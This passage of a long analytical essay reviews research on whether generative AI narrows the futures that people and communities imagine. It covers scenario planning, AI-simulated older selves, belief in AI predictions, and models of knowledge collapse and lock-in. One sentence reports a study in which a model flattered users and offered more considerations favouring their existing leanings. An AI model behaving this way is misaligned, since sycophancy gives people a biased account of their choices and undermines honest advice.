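Carlsen also shows how to measure the variety of a set of scenarios with a method called scenario diversity analysis, which calculates the distance between each pair. A larger distance means the two scenarios differ more. His example is the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs), five stories about how the world could develop until 2100, which climate researchers combine with projections of warming. The table lists the pairs from most similar to most different.

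| Pair of stories | Distance |
|---|---|
| Middle of the road (SSP2) and inequality (SSP4) | 2.2 |
| Sustainability (SSP1) and middle of the road (SSP2) | 3.7 |
| Regional rivalry (SSP3) and inequality (SSP4) | 3.7 |
| Sustainability (SSP1) and inequality (SSP4) | 3.9 |
| Sustainability (SSP1) and growth on fossil fuels (SSP5) | 3.9 |
| Middle of the road (SSP2) and regional rivalry (SSP3) | 3.9 |
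| Middle of the road (SSP2) and growth on fossil fuels (SSP5) | 4.6 |
| Inequality (SSP4) and growth on fossil fuels (SSP5) | 4.8 |
| Regional rivalry (SSP3) and growth on fossil fuels (SSP5) | 5.5 |
| Sustainability (SSP1) and regional rivalry (SSP3) | 5.6 |

Such a table can help planners who have time for only some of the stories. SSP1, SSP3 and SSP5 have the highest mean distance of any three stories, at 5.0. SSP1, SSP2 and SSP4 have a mean of only 3.3, so planners who chose them would prepare for a much narrower range with the same amount of work.

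Carlsen then gave the five stories to ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), asked it to compare them, and got an answer he considers relatively good in less than 15 minutes. ChatGPT grouped SSP2 with SSP4, which is the closest pair in the table. It also grouped SSP1 with SSP5 on the grounds that both focus on "sustainable development", but their distance of 3.9 is only slightly below the average of 4.2, and SSP5 describes a world that runs on fossil fuels. It picked SSP3 as the most unusual story, though SSP5 is marginally more unusual by average distance from the others (4.70, compared with 4.68).

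Carlsen presents this as an example of how AI could help build diverse sets, but ChatGPT only compared stories that people had already written. The SSPs are also among the most discussed scenarios in the world, so the model had probably learned about them in training. The test doesn't show that a model can invent five futures as different from each other as the SSPs, or a seventh archetype.

Abdelwahed and colleagues do generate sets of scenarios, but their program, Polyscene, uses AI planning instead of a language model. It follows explicit rules about which events can happen and what they change. For a study of possible wars among six countries, an analyst lists the 15 pairs of countries, each of which can be at war or at peace, giving 2¹⁵, or 32,768, conceivable outcomes. The program finds every outcome that a chain of at most five events can reach from the starting situation and writes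 one scenario for each.

Polyscene produced eight scenarios starting from January 2021. In them, five of the pairs went to war, including all three that did so in reality by January 2026. Its designers knew about those wars when they wrote up the study, so this is weaker evidence of foresight than a forecast would be. The program guarantees that no two scenarios end the same way, and it doesn't favour likely or familiar endings. But its scenarios can differ only in the factors the analyst listed. A language model can bring in something that nobody listed, but it may write the same story twice.

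### How planners use language models

In mid-2025, the OECD and the World Economic Forum surveyed 167 foresight experts in 55 countries. Two-thirds already used AI in their work, according to the World Economic Forum's *What AI’s role in strategic foresight tells us about the future* (2025). Most used it for early research, such as summarizing reports and grouping signs of change, and only 10% named scenario development as its main benefit. Some complained that the results were shallow or derivative, or that English-language and Western sources dominated them.

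*Envisioning the Future Using Generative AI* (Zoccarato, Toletti and Lettieri, 2025) studied innovation managers who wrote scenarios with ChatGPT and found three approaches. Some managers delegated the whole task, others had ChatGPT expand on what they already believed, and others looked up information and worked it into their own thinking step by step. Their approach affected how deep and diverse the results were, and whether ChatGPT challenged or reinforced their assumptions.

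Zoccarato and colleagues recommend full delegation for exploring new ideas. That makes sense for a single manager, who will probably read something unfamiliar, but is less convincing for an industry. If managers at ten competing companies all delegate the task, they may receive much the same future, just as nine people in the toy experiment came up with the same castle. Managers who have ChatGPT expand on their own beliefs may each learn less but remain more different from one another, if their beliefs differed to begin with.

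Zoccarato and colleagues also found that ChatGPT's scenarios focus on broad developments rather than individual events or characters. A town council can use a scenario like this to plan its budget, but residents may find it hard to imagine themselves in it.

### Recycling in a Swedish city

In *Co-Creating the Future with AI*, Persson, Amann and colleagues tried to give the people who would use the scenarios more control over them. They worked with ten managers of the municipal energy and environmental company in Borås, Sweden, on the future of recycling. Experts usually ask participants for ideas and return later with finished scenarios. The researchers wanted the managers to see how their choices became a story, and to feel that the story was theirs.

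The managers had helped to draw up a table of seven themes in an earlier workshop. Five had two possible directions, such as more or less reuse of products. The other two had three directions each. Individuals, private companies or the public sector could handle most of the waste, and energy could be plentiful, uncertain or scarce. Choosing one direction per theme gives 288 possible combinations (2⁵ × 3²). Two groups each chose a combination, and a facilitator entered each one into ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and asked for a scenario. The managers did not see the prompting because they were listening to a presentation.

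Persson and colleagues described the two scenarios as "somewhat similar in style and semantics". Much of the similarity came from the managers rather than ChatGPT, because both groups had chosen the same direction for four of the seven themes. Both wanted more reuse, digital tracking of most products and as much recycling as possible, and both expected products to become more complex. Two groups choosing at random would have agreed on about three themes, so this overlap is weak evidence of whether the managers thought alike.

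One group wrote that the public sector handles most of the waste, and the other wrote that private companies do. Neither list indicated which works better, but ChatGPT added judgments of both. In the first scenario, public management contributes to "more efficient and sustainable resource management". In the second, private management leads to "a lack of coordination and efficiency in recycling systems". The second group also called for more reuse and the greatest possible recycling, yet ChatGPT's scenario describes recycling as harder and less efficient.

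The model seems to have turned one list into a good future and the other into a bad one, and then adjusted the details to match. The second list's volatile energy prices and more complicated sorting may have prompted this. Two drafts from an old model can't establish a pattern, but they show how a default can settle a political question that the participants had left open. The managers noticed at least some of this. Some of them thought that one or more trends ChatGPT had presented as good news were bad, which started a discussion, and the managers revised the drafts with the facilitators.

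Six of the ten managers answered a survey afterwards. They tended to agree that helping to create a scenario gave them a sense of ownership and that ChatGPT had added value. Only half thought that their own scenario captured the future best, so they had not simply become attached to what they had made. As at the museum, nobody did the same exercise without AI. The managers also read a ready-made ChatGPT scenario before they chose their own combination, which may have caused some fixation.

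### Scenarios made with and without AI

A direct test of narrowing would give many groups the same planning task, let half of them use a model, and measure how much the scenarios differ from group to group. No published study seems to have done this. Some studies have compared scenario work with and without AI, but they mostly counted what participants produced or studied how they worked.

In *Leveraging Generative AI for Expanding Strategic Thinking*, Wu (2025) ran four-hour workshops with 32 managers from three Taiwanese companies. One group worked with whiteboards and sticky notes, and two used an assistant based on Google's Gemini. The groups with AI listed an average of 25.5 outside forces that could affect their company, compared with 14 in the group without it, and 12.5 possible responses, compared with 7. But each group produced three scenarios. With only three groups, the differences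 in the lists could be due to chance or to differences between the companies.

Even a reliable increase would not rule out narrowing, because people's lists can overlap more even as they grow longer, as they did in Anderson and colleagues' brainstorming experiment. Wu did not check how many of the forces on the two AI groups' lists were the same.

*Outsmarting uncertainty*, an article from Queensland University of Technology, describes a government pilot project that used language models to produce eight scenarios instead of the usual four and cut the cost by about 60%. The article calls this "greater diversity and depth". Eight scenarios can cover a wider range of futures than four, but they could also be two versions of each of the same four. A distance table like Carlsen's would show which. The lower cost matters either way, because it could make scenario planning affordable for small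 towns that would otherwise have no scenarios.

In *Envisioning the future through AI* (Zoccarato, Toletti and Lettieri, 2025), people who work on healthcare innovation wrote scenarios with and without ChatGPT. The tool changed the stories they told and affected the balance of power among them. Similarly, at the museum, one participant became central to the discussion after a picture featured their idea.

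Kozachek's study of older GPT models comes closest to comparing variety, because it also counted words. She collected 1,080 one-sentence scenarios about Europe from the reports of public institutions and had each model write the same number on the same 12 subjects. The human-written scenarios used 4,002 different words and GPT-4's used 2,261, or 44% fewer, although its sentences were only about 14% shorter. Among the models, a version of GPT-3 that she had trained on the human-written scenarios used the most different words, at 2,834.

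The comparison favours people, because their sentences came from many organizations, while GPT-4 wrote all of its sentences in response to one form of request. A smaller vocabulary also doesn't prove that the futures were more alike, though some clearly were. When Kozachek asked GPT-4 about ecology in Europe, it described renewable hydrogen as a "mainstream" energy carrier by 2030, a "vital" one by 2040 and an "integral part" of the energy landscape by 2050. GPT-3.5 gave an identical sentence about hydrogen for all three years. The specialists who judged a sample of the scenarios nevertheless rated the human-made ones as the least human-like.

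## Personal choices: AI-generated future selves and AI predictions

Someone deciding alone whether to go to law school has nobody else to point out what a model leaves out. Two recent experiments tested how AI affects the futures people consider for themselves. In one, people talked to AI-generated versions of their older selves, and some chose a path they had not thought of before. In the other, people gave up guaranteed money because they believed an AI had predicted their choice.

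### Meeting an older self

For *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins* (2025), Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues recruited 192 people aged 18 to 28 in the United States. Each described a decision they were considering for the next year, gave two options (A and B) and said which they leaned towards. Most decisions concerned education, careers or moving. Participants also answered questions about the work, family and lifestyle they hoped to have in 30 years, then uploaded a photo and a voice recording.

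The system aged the participant's photo by 30 years, animated it and gave it a copy of their voice. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote "memories" of a life in which the participant had chosen a particular option, and used them to answer questions. Most conversations lasted seven to ten minutes in total. The researchers randomly assigned participants to meet an older self who had chosen A, one who had chosen B, both, or both plus a third who had chosen a new option, C. A control group of 37 thought the decision over in their usual way.

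To produce option C, the model identified the type of decision and suggested another option of that type that suited the participant's goals. For example, someone who was torn between becoming a doctor and an engineer and had mentioned a passion for teaching might meet a future self who is a professor of bioengineering.

| Older selves participants met | People | Change | Share | Share in control group |
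|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 38 | Switched to A | 18.4% | 8.1% |
| B | 39 | Switched to B | 15.4% | 5.3% |
| A and B | 38 | Switched to either A or B | 34.2% | 10.8% |
| A, B and C | 40 | Chose a new option | 20.0% | 2.7% |

The evidence that a single older self is persuasive is weak. Poonsiriwong and colleagues call the first two differences marginally significant, but 18.4% is only seven people and 8.1% is three. A standard two-sided test on those counts gives a p-value of about 0.3, so chance alone would often produce such a gap. The researchers also report the control group's rate of switching to B as 5.3% in one comparison and 2.7% in another. The evidence for the other two results is stronger, with p-values of about 0.03 on the same test.

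### In what sense choice expanded

People who met all three older selves had one more path to consider, and eight of the 40 chose it. According to Science News' *Struggling with a hard life choice?*, the researchers gave the control group no suggestion and only asked whether they would choose a path they had not considered before. An option that nobody has named is hard to choose, so the sevenfold difference mainly shows that some people will take up a specific suggestion. A friend or a printed list of careers might have had the same effect.

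Simon van Baal, a decision scientist at the University of Leeds, told Science News that he wished the control group had talked to a real person. He also pointed out that companies can attract people to worse products because the products are new, and option C may also have benefited from being new.

The new option was also limited to the same kind of decision, so someone torn between two careers got a third career. A third career does not help them see that, as the Oxford philosopher Ruth Chang argues, no option in a truly hard choice is objectively better, and the rational response may be to wait until they are ready to commit.

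### Whether the system also steered people

Every older self was happy with their path because the researchers had told the model to describe the best realistic version of each. They left out bad outcomes because imagining these can cause distress, but this also removed the main reasons a person might have for rejecting an option. For example, someone who had never thought of becoming a professor met a contented professor with their own face and voice, but no version of themselves who had failed to get the job.

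Poonsiriwong and colleagues warn that a careers app with commercial partners could show vivid older selves only for the jobs those partners want to fill. They recommend showing several paths by default. When people met older selves for both options, A and B, eight switched to A and five to B, so seeing both did not push the group strongly in one direction. But people learn little about the risks of either path from two equally flattering portraits.

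*Future You* (Albrecht, Yin and colleagues, 2025), a related experiment with 92 people, found that an older self in a text chat strengthened people's sense of connection to their future about as much as one with a voice or an animated face. An ordinary chatbot may therefore produce much of this effect. People who found the conversation more persuasive also tended to feel more connected afterwards. In the study of life decisions, however, that sense of connection grew about as much in the control group as in the others, so thinking about the future without AI may be enough to strengthen it.

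*Possible You*, by Pataranutaporn, Winson and colleagues, compared showing people one possible career with showing them six. Among 209 people aged 18 to 24, those who saw six felt more connected to their future selves than a control group that browsed a government careers website. The effect of seeing one was smaller and not statistically significant. Commitment to a career showed the opposite pattern, but neither of those effects was significant. The researchers suggest exploring many futures first and concentrating on one later, as Dator does in his workshops.

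Whether ordinary chatbot advice widens a person's options may depend on their income and background. Ngangoue, Schotter and Wang (2026), in *Life's Big Decisions in the Age of AI*, asked ChatGPT about decisions such as marriage, children and education while varying these details about the person seeking advice. The advice tended to support the choices that low-income groups already make, but to prompt high-income groups to reconsider theirs. If real users get the same kind of advice, the people who have had the fewest chances to explore other futures will get the least encouragement to do so, which could contribute to aspirational harm.

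AI advice can also move people away from their initial leanings. It did so on average in an experiment with 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*), even though the model flattered people and offered more considerations in favour of their leanings than against them.

### Giving up a guaranteed dollar

The second experiment involved no advice. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, adapted Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about prediction and rational choice that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. Their version has five steps:

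1. The participant sees two boxes. Box A always contains $1, and Box B contains either $3 or nothing.
2. The researchers say that an AI has already predicted whether the participant will take only Box B or both boxes.
3. If the AI predicted "only Box B", there is $3 in Box B. If it predicted "both", Box B is empty.
4. The participant does not learn the prediction, and nothing they do now can change what is in the box.
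5. The participant takes either Box B or both boxes and keeps the money.

| | Takes only Box B | Takes both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| AI predicted "only Box B" | $3 | $4 |
| AI predicted "both" | $0 | $1 |

Taking both boxes pays $1 more whatever the AI predicted. Even so, 41% of the 100 people who heard about an AI prediction took only Box B, compared with 26% of the 100 people who believed that a random wheel had decided its contents. In a second study of 601 people, 42 to 45% took only Box B with an AI, compared with 15.3% with a random generator.

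Across both studies, the AI raised the odds of giving up the dollar by a factor of 3.39 (95% confidence interval 2.45 to 4.70). Odds are the number who gave it up divided by the number who didn't, so this does not mean that 3.39 times as many people gave it up. On average, participants in the AI groups gave up about 43 cents. That is 10.7% of the $4 available if the AI always predicted "only Box B", and 42.9% of the $1 available if it always predicted "both".

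No AI had predicted anything. In the first study, the researchers programmed the supposed predictor always to choose "only Box B". In the second study, half of the AI group chatted with GPT-4.1 first and the other half only read that an AI system had made a prediction, but the effect was about the same in both halves. The experiment therefore tests belief in a prediction and provides no evidence about exposure to generated pictures or text.

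### Why people took only one box

Naito and Shirado think many participants treated their own choice as evidence of what the AI had predicted. Suppose someone believes that the prediction will match their choice with probability p, whichever choice they make. Their expected winnings are:

only Box B: 3p

both boxes: 1 + 3(1 − p) = 4 − 3p

Taking only Box B is better when 3p is greater than 4 − 3p, that is, when p is above two-thirds. Participants in the AI groups of the second study estimated on average that the AI would be right 62 to 63% of the time, although the researchers had told them nothing about its accuracy. At 62%, Box B alone is worth $1.86 and both boxes are worth $2.14, so the average estimate was slightly too low to justify giving up the dollar. People who took one box and people who took both gave similar estimates.

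Naito and Shirado conclude that it must also matter how far people expect to act as they had anticipated. They inferred this from the choices and didn't measure it directly. Some participants gave explanations that fit this account, such as the one who wrote that the prediction "completely changed my strategy". Other explanations don't fit it. One participant expected the AI to predict the option with the guaranteed dollar, "so I chose the other option". If that guess had been right, Box B would have been empty and the participant would have won nothing. This participant was trying to outwit the AI and had apparently misunderstood the payoffs, despite passing a comprehension test.

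The claim about narrowing is also an interpretation, because Naito and Shirado did not ask participants which outcomes they had considered. In their account, someone who takes only Box B considers only the two outcomes in which the prediction is right and disregards the other two, $4 and $0.

### Job interviews and repeated predictions

A third study, with 303 people, used imaginary situations closer to real life. In one, the participant has finished interviewing at a company whose AI predicts whether candidates will also interview elsewhere. The company makes offers only to candidates it expects won't interview elsewhere, and it has already decided. Another equally attractive company then offers the participant an interview. Declining it can't affect the first company's decision, but it closes off a possible career.

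Across three such situations, people gave up the extra opportunity in 26.7% of cases with an AI prediction and 10.6% with no prediction. The share was 36.6% when human experts made the prediction, so the effect is not specific to AI. The effect is also not new. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) discusses a 1992 experiment by Shafir and Tversky in which 65% of participants took only one box. However, Shafir and Tversky had told participants that the predictor was usually right, and the stakes were only about a dollar.

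In the fourth study, 201 people played the box game five times and saw the prediction after each round. For about half of them, the AI always predicted "both", which left Box B empty. The share of this group who took only Box B fell to 30.6% by the last round. This was still twice the 15.3% in the earlier study's random groups, but those groups played only once, and the fourth study had no random group.

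As more people took both boxes, the AI's unchanged predictions became more accurate. Naito and Shirado call this a self-fulfilling prophecy. A simpler explanation is that people who kept finding Box B empty learned to take the dollar. In either case, someone who looked only at the accuracy might conclude that the AI was getting better at understanding people.

### Offering options and announcing a prediction

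A careers chatbot could show an 18-year-old four paths she might take, or it could tell her that she will probably stay near home and work in a shop. The two experiments suggest that seeing several possible futures can add a path to those she is considering, while a prediction may lead her to act as if other paths were already closed.

No experiment has compared the two approaches directly, and the box game differs from the second. Its participants knew that a prediction existed but not what it was, and the money in Box B depended on it. No such reward depends on a chatbot's remark about working in a shop. The box game is more like an employer, a university or a bank acting on its predictions, because people then have a reason to behave like someone with a favourable prediction.

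The evidence for expansion is also limited. Only 40 people met all three older selves, so the true share who would choose the new option could plausibly be anywhere from about one in ten to one in three. The researchers recorded participants' intentions straight after the conversation, and those who had changed their minds reported weaker intentions to follow through.

A larger and longer study suggests that some might act anyway. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 British adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Two to three weeks later, about 75% of those who had discussed their health, career or relationships reported following its advice. Their well-being was no better than that of a control group that had talked about hobbies.

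An option and a prediction can also be hard to tell apart within one conversation. The older selves introduced themselves as "you from 30 years in the future" and described how things had turned out, as if that future had already happened. Poonsiriwong and colleagues recommend labels such as "This is one possible future, not a prediction", but they did not test whether these work. Warning people about biased autocomplete did not stop it from shifting their opinions, so a label may not be enough. Researchers could test this by showing all participants the same futures, describing them as possible to half and as likely to the other half, and then asking which other futures they could imagine for themselves.

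Neither experiment measured collective diversity. Poonsiriwong and colleagues did not report how similar the suggestions for option C were across the 40 participants, so the model may have offered many of them the same few careers.

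## What could happen over years of shared use

In most experiments, a single use of AI has only a small effect on collective diversity. Over several years, the effect could fade as people get used to the tools, or grow as one person's AI-assisted work becomes material for other people and new models.

The outcome depends on how much variety shared use removes and how much other sources add. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the futures a town's residents imagine have a variety of 100, and each year of shared use removes 5% of what is left. After 20 years, 36 remains. But if newcomers, events and arguments add 4 points a year, variety levels off at 80, where the gain equals the loss. If they add only 2 points, it levels off at 40. Experiments have measured the loss but rarely what people add back. Some of the loss lasts after people stop using AI. To study the longer term, researchers have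 turned to mathematical models, records of real use, and loops between AI models.

### Pictures passed back and forth between two models

Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025), in *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, built an image-generation loop with no people in it. Stable Diffusion XL drew a picture from a prompt, another model, LLaVA, described the picture, and the description became the next prompt. Each run lasted 100 rounds. A search program selected 100 starting prompts that were as different from one another as possible. The researchers ran each prompt with LLaVA at seven temperatures from 0.1 to 1.3, making 700 runs.

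One run started with a prime minister studying strategy documents and trying to win public support for a fragile peace deal. The pictures changed from a politician with a newspaper to people reading in a library, and then to a luxurious red room. Other runs ended with lighthouses in storms, Gothic cathedrals, palaces or cities at night. A grouping program sorted all the final descriptions into 12 motifs. Higher temperatures made the changes between rounds larger, but the runs still ended with much the same kinds of pictures.

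Hintze and colleagues saw similar convergence when they paired four image generators with four models that describe images, in 16 combinations. In longer runs of up to 1,000 rounds, the pictures settled after about 100 but sometimes switched suddenly to another generic motif several hundred rounds later, according to Scimex's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them*.

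The number 12 is approximate, because the program puts every description into a group, and one group covers both landscapes and animals. Some loss of variety was also almost inevitable because the starting texts were chosen to be so different. The paper's claim that diversity "collapses entirely" is too strong, since the process still ends in a dozen kinds of picture, but the recurring lighthouses and palaces are easy to see in the printed results.

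Nobody retrained either model during the experiment, so the drift must come from the exchange itself. A description leaves out much of what is in a picture. The image generator fills the gaps with its default output, and the next description includes those defaults as if somebody had asked for them. Neither model has access to the original text, so a lost detail can return only by chance.

Model collapse is a different process, in which rare material disappears because developers train new models on the output of older ones. Fresh human data can prevent this under some conditions. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) reports that a variety of models also helps.

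People who pass information along a chain also converge. Hintze and colleagues cite the psychologist Frederic Bartlett's experiments, in which stories retold from memory drifted towards what the participants expected. But a chain is a poor model of a society, because each member sees only the previous version. In a society, people remember their own ideas, as the visitors to the Japanese science museum did when one of them asked where the park had gone. They also have other sources and can refuse a picture they dislike. The loop is a better model of automated work, such as a program that summarizes residents' letters, passes the summary to an image generator and then writes a brochure about the result. Each step can replace more of the letters' content with defaults if nobody checks its output against the letters.

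### Peterson's model of knowledge collapse

*AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) includes people in the process and lets them choose between easy AI answers and research that takes more effort. It defines knowledge collapse as a progressive narrowing of the information available to people and of what they think is worth looking for. The second part matters because even an open archive is of little use if everyone believes it contains nothing valuable.

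His model represents all knowledge of a subject as a bell-shaped curve, with common ideas in the middle and rare ones in the tails. In each of 100 rounds, 25 people decide whether to take a sample from the whole curve, take a cheaper AI sample, or do nothing. In the standard version, AI samples come only from within 0.75 standard deviations of the middle, which covers a little over half of the curve. Public knowledge is an estimate of the curve from the latest 100 samples. A person's payoff is the amount by which their sample brings this estimate closer to the truth:

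payoff = distance from the truth before − distance from the truth after

The distance is 0 if the two curves are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. When the tails are missing from public knowledge, a rare idea pays well and a familiar one pays little. People don't know the payoff in advance, so they estimate the value of each kind of sample from earlier results:

new estimate = old estimate + η × (latest payoff − old estimate)

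The learning rate η determines how quickly they adjust. (The paper prints the two terms in brackets in the opposite order, which would move estimates away from the evidence and is presumably a mistake.)

Public knowledge ends up at a distance of 0.09 from the truth when AI samples cost as much as research, 0.22 when AI is 20% cheaper, and 0.40 when it is 50% cheaper. The last distance is more than four times the first, although the paper gives it as 3.2 times.

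These results depend heavily on what Peterson calls generations. Every ten rounds, a new generation treats the range of public knowledge as all there is to know, and the AI then samples from the middle of that narrower range. If everyone used only AI, sampling from the middle once would leave a bell curve with about 42% of its original spread, and the next generation would narrow it again. Without generations, the tails become thinner but the loss doesn't keep getting worse. The generations can also stand for layers of AI, such as an AI summary of an AI-written article based on other AI-edited text.

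In the model, collapse is less severe or doesn't happen if people quickly notice that rare knowledge has become valuable, or if the price difference is small. The effect is also minimal if the AI covers two standard deviations on either side of the middle. Peterson recommends public support for rare knowledge and warns against building AI systems that depend on one another's output.

Payoffs probably do less to correct the narrowing of imagined futures. Someone who finds a forgotten fact can often show that it is true and useful, but a resident who imagines an unusual 2050 can't prove its value for decades. The model also measures how far beliefs are from the truth, and hopes aren't true or false, so a town could lose many of its hopes for the future without anyone's beliefs becoming less accurate.

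In a newer model, from *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026), general knowledge eventually vanishes if AI advice passes a certain level of accuracy and people readily reduce their own effort in response. Better ways of sharing and pooling what people learn always make this less likely in the model. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026), a critique of this kind of model, objects that nobody has measured how strongly people's effort responds to AI. It also rejects as out of date the assumption that AI can't create general knowledge.

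There is some evidence that people contribute less to public knowledge when they can easily get answers in private. A study cited in *A Theory of Information, Variation, and Artificial Intelligence* (Ghafouri, 2025) found that activity on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, fell by 16% in the weeks after ChatGPT's launch. The range of questions didn't necessarily narrow, though, since people may have taken only the routine ones to ChatGPT.

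### The lock-in hypothesis

In Peterson's model, the AI does not learn from people's opinions. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) add this learning in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*. In their account, models learn beliefs from users, repeat them back with apparent authority, and then learn the strengthened beliefs. Lock-in is a state in which one set of ideas or values is dominant and persistent, and the alternatives are marginal or gone.

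Their mathematical model has one AI and N − 1 people, all trying to estimate the same unknown number. Each person regularly makes an imprecise measurement of it. The AI combines everyone's beliefs and reports the result, and each person combines that report with their own measurements. People never talk to one another. They treat the AI's report as independent evidence, although it includes their own earlier beliefs, so they count the same evidence twice.

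Let λ₁ be the weight the AI gives each person's belief and λ₂ the weight each person gives the AI's. A weight of 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own. The group locks in to a false belief when:

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

The left side is the factor that multiplies confidence each time it passes from the people to the AI and back. If the factor is 0.5, this recycled confidence halves on every pass, and new measurements eventually correct any mistake. If it is 1.1, the recycled confidence grows more than a hundredfold in 50 passes. The evidence from measurements grows only at a steady rate, so the group becomes certain of whatever its first few measurements happened to suggest.

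With 100 users, lock-in only requires both weights to exceed 0.1, which is a low threshold. But Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that trust in each individual usually falls as a group grows. If the AI gave each of the 100 users a weight of 0.01, the left side would equal λ₂, and lock-in would require people to trust the AI more than themselves. The result therefore depends on how strongly a real model's training responds to its users' combined confidence, which nobody outside the companies has measured.

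The researchers also simulated 100 people with GPT-4.1 Nano. Each simulated person had an opinion on a question from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for young people, and consulted a supposed expert, which was the same model summarizing the group's opinions. On all four questions tested, the group ended near one extreme, at about 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. This shows the process can work in ordinary language, but the simulated people had no new evidence and were all the same model. Personas from one model already vary less than real people, as Dong and Yakura found with metaphors.

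Finally, Qiu and colleagues looked for signs of the loop in WildChat, the collection of real conversations that also supplied the questions for *Artificial Hivemind*. They extracted concepts from about 838,000 conversations spanning a year and focused on those about morality, politics or religion. The variety of these concepts fell in GPT-4 users' messages but rose in those of GPT-3.5 users.

The evidence was more consistent around the dates when the site switched to a new model version. On the main measure, the trend in variety turned downward after all three switches that the researchers could test. When they compared the most active users with themselves over time, all six measures also pointed downward, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

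A new version differs from the old one in many ways besides having learned from more recent users. For example, it might handle some tasks better and so attract different requests. The messages also may not reflect what people believed. Qiu and colleagues say they don't know why the drops occurred and call the evidence preliminary. They mention forces that could work against lock-in, such as fact-checking, AI abilities that don't come from human opinions, and users who learn to explore more with the tools.

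### The study behind the "vicious cycle" reports

In October 2026, the headline of Cawley's *AI chatbots are slowly choking humanity* (2026) warned that a "vicious cycle" could cause global knowledge collapse. The article appears to stem from a University of Copenhagen press release from the week before, *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026). The underlying paper, *What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025), measures how varied models' claims about the world are but doesn't track any such cycle.

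Wright and colleagues asked 27 models about 155 topics, from nuclear weapons to K-pop, with 200 different wordings for each topic. A program split the answers into 70 million separate claims and grouped those with the same meaning. The researchers then calculated an effective number of claims for each topic:

effective number = exp(−Σ p ln p)

Each p is the share of claims with one particular meaning. This formula gives more weight to rare items than the one De Rosa Palmini and colleagues used for pictures. The earlier example of 30 office pictures and four other groups of five scores 3.4 with this formula and 2.5 with theirs.

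GPT-5, the most varied model, averaged 2,621, while the top 40 Google results for each topic averaged 3,110, which is 18.7% more. The press release reverses the comparison and says that GPT-5 is at least 18.7% less varied than Google, but the correct figure is 15.7%.

The trend was also more encouraging than the headline, with the variety of claims increasing from late 2022 to 2025 in every model family except Qwen. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* found that a model's answers to the same question had become more alike. These findings can both be true, because an answer with more claims raises the effective number even if every user gets the same answer. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar, 2026) still found that leading models often reduce a large set of valid answers to a few standard ones.

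Web search could create a vicious cycle. Models in Wright and colleagues' study made far more varied claims when they could draw on search results, with an average of about 1,600 compared with 940 from memory alone. This advantage depends on varied web pages, and AI now writes about half of article-style pages, according to an estimate in Axios' *AI's brain is getting bloated with AI content* (2026). Detecting AI text would not solve the problem, because people can also repeat AI's ideas in their own words. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of a writer who gets a list of the best films from ChatGPT and then writes the article themselves. It adds that writers could cause a similar problem before AI by all relying on Google's top results, though copying has since become much easier.

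### What could restore variety

*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes a simulation in which people could learn for themselves, copy one another or copy an AI that followed the population's average. In simpler versions, easy copying brought the population no lasting benefit. Copying did bring a lasting benefit when people could override the AI and learn for themselves after something they had copied failed. But people won't learn whether a picture of 2050 is wrong until much later, so they need other reasons to reject it.

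People may get tired of the models' default outputs. Once readers associate a phrase with chatbots, writers have a reason to avoid it, and the same could happen with solar panels and hanging gardens in pictures of the future. This would help most with patterns that people can recognize in a single picture.

Earlier mass media do not suggest a single outcome either. Peterson notes that people after the Second World War worried that a few television channels would make everyone alike. But in the 1950s and 1960s, more varied local radio stations spread, some for ethnic minorities or unusual musical tastes. Then scandals over payments for playing records led to rules that moved the choice of music from individual DJs to central music directors. In this case, variety depended on who chose the content as well as on the technology.

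Ghafouri argues that sameness can even produce new variety. Specialists in different fields often can't use one another's knowledge because they write in different ways. If AI turns that knowledge into standard pieces in plain language, each field becomes more uniform, but people can combine the pieces more easily, so the number of different futures they imagine could rise. For example, a housing officer might adapt an idea from a fisheries report that only people in the industry could once have understood.

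Ghafouri's argument is theoretical and depends on people actively questioning and combining what they get from AI. He admits that the habits that make people accept a fluent answer also make them less likely to do this. His argument relies on research showing that influential work tends to combine mostly conventional material with a few unusual elements, so those elements have to survive the standardization. Easier combination adds variety only if people combine different pieces or combine them differently. When people were asked to invent a toy by combining a brick and a fan, nine ChatGPT users came up with the same castle.

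### Measurements over time

The accounts predict different changes, so researchers could test them against one another.

| Account | What should happen if it is right | What researchers could record |
|---|---|---|
| Drift between models | Original ideas disappear with each AI step, even if the models never change | Which ideas remain after each step, with and without a person checking |
| Knowledge collapse | People use fewer other sources, and newcomers believe that fewer futures are possible | Where people looked, and how many different futures they can describe without AI |
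| Lock-in | People become more certain without new evidence, and variety falls after a model learns from its users | Confidence and variety before and after an update |
| Recombination | Ideas within each field become more alike, but more futures combine distant fields | Which fields the parts of each future come from |
| Recovery | Variety falls at first and returns as people notice the repetition | The same group's futures every year |

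The most useful study would return to the same people every year, add new young people each time, and ask everyone to describe their town in 2050 without AI's help. Researchers would have to measure variety the same way every year and include people who rarely use AI. If the futures those people describe also become more alike, the cause may be AI-written material around them or something unrelated, such as a new national plan. Comparing towns with very different levels of AI use would help to separate these explanations.

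Testing for lock-in requires an experiment. A company could randomly assign users to one of two models that were identical except that one had learned from recent users. If variety fell equally in both groups, the model's learning from users would not be the cause. Researchers outside the companies could use a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers, as Qiu and colleagues suggest, but this could test only how the answers affect people.

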